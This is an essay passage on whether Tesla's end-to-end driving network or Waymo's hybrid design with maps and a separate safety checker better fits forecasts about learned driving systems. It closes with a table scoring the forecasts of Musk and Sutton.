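Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the newer design. Its parts exchange learned lists of numbers, and training can adjust all the parts at once, as in an end-to-end network. One part is a language model that also takes in images and can recognise that a burning vehicle is a reason to turn around, even if the lane beside it is clear. Waymo uses large models to train smaller ones that are fast enough to run in the car.

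But Waymo also keeps explicit descriptions of objects and roads, so that a separate checker can test each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. The checker also uses learning, and Waymo doesn't say how much of it people wrote.

The company has also found scaling laws for driving. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 models on 447,000 hours of driving to predict how road users would move. Prediction errors fell steadily as training compute increased, and so did failures when the researchers adapted the models to drive in simulation. The best use of ten times as much compute was to make the model about 4.3 times as large and train it on about 2.8 times as many examples.

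Two details support Tesla's side. For the same compute, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needed more data, which makes a large fleet valuable. The error also seemed to be approaching a floor. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that limited data, overlapping examples and simplified inputs caused this. The models received road lines, traffic-light states and boxes around road users instead of images. If those hand-defined inputs caused the floor, a network that learned from images might reach a lower error.

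Tesla still supports its network by choosing where the service runs, giving each car a route and employing remote operators. These supports contain much less driving knowledge than a hand-written planner, but they reduce the number of situations the network has to handle alone.

### A late forecast or a wrong one?

Tesla's progress in 2026 suggests that what it forecast is happening, but later than it predicted. Its cars now carry passengers without a driver, using a network trained mainly on human driving, and their unsupervised mileage grew about fivefold between late July and the end of September. Waymo's move to fewer and larger models supports the same conclusion. Waymo's maps and checks may be useful now only because learned models are not yet good enough, much as hand-written evaluation was useful in chess until 2020.

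The argument that the forecast was wrong is that serious mistakes have to be very rare. Human drivers in Waymo's areas have an injury crash about once every 265,000 miles. A network can imitate ordinary driving well and still fail in the few situations where a mistake would be serious, and a company can't just let it fail and try again, as it could in Go. A separate check can stop some of those failures without anyone understanding the network. The only company with strong evidence of safe driving at scale uses such a check.

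That evidence doesn't show that the check is the reason. Waymo also has better sensors, more than 15 years of experience and a cautious approach to new cities. Waymo could help show how much the check matters by publishing how often it rejects a plan that would have caused a crash. If that almost never happens, the hand-built limits matter little.

Tesla reports that its driverless miles are growing by at least 10% a week, which would take the total past 18 million by about March 2027. A low rate of serious crashes by then, with full reporting and few remote interventions, would support the view that the predicted outcome was only delayed. If Tesla's crash rate stayed well above Waymo's over tens of millions of miles, the cause could still be its reliance on cameras rather than end-to-end learning. Only an end-to-end system with lidar would separate the two explanations.

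### Verdict

Both columns are judged on Waymo, the leading service.

| Mark | Musk in 2019 | Sutton |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | None | Half |
| Date | None | No date given |
| Mechanism | Half | Half |
| Generality | Half | Half |

Musk's forecast gets no credit for outcome because Waymo leads in both mileage and evidence of safety. It gets half credit for mechanism because learning from large amounts of driving data was necessary, but Waymo also used lidar, detailed maps and separate checks.

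Sutton gets half credit for outcome and mechanism because large learned models lead only when combined with structure that people designed. The generality mark is provisional and would fall to no credit if Waymo's checks turned out to depend on a large body of hand-written driving rules.
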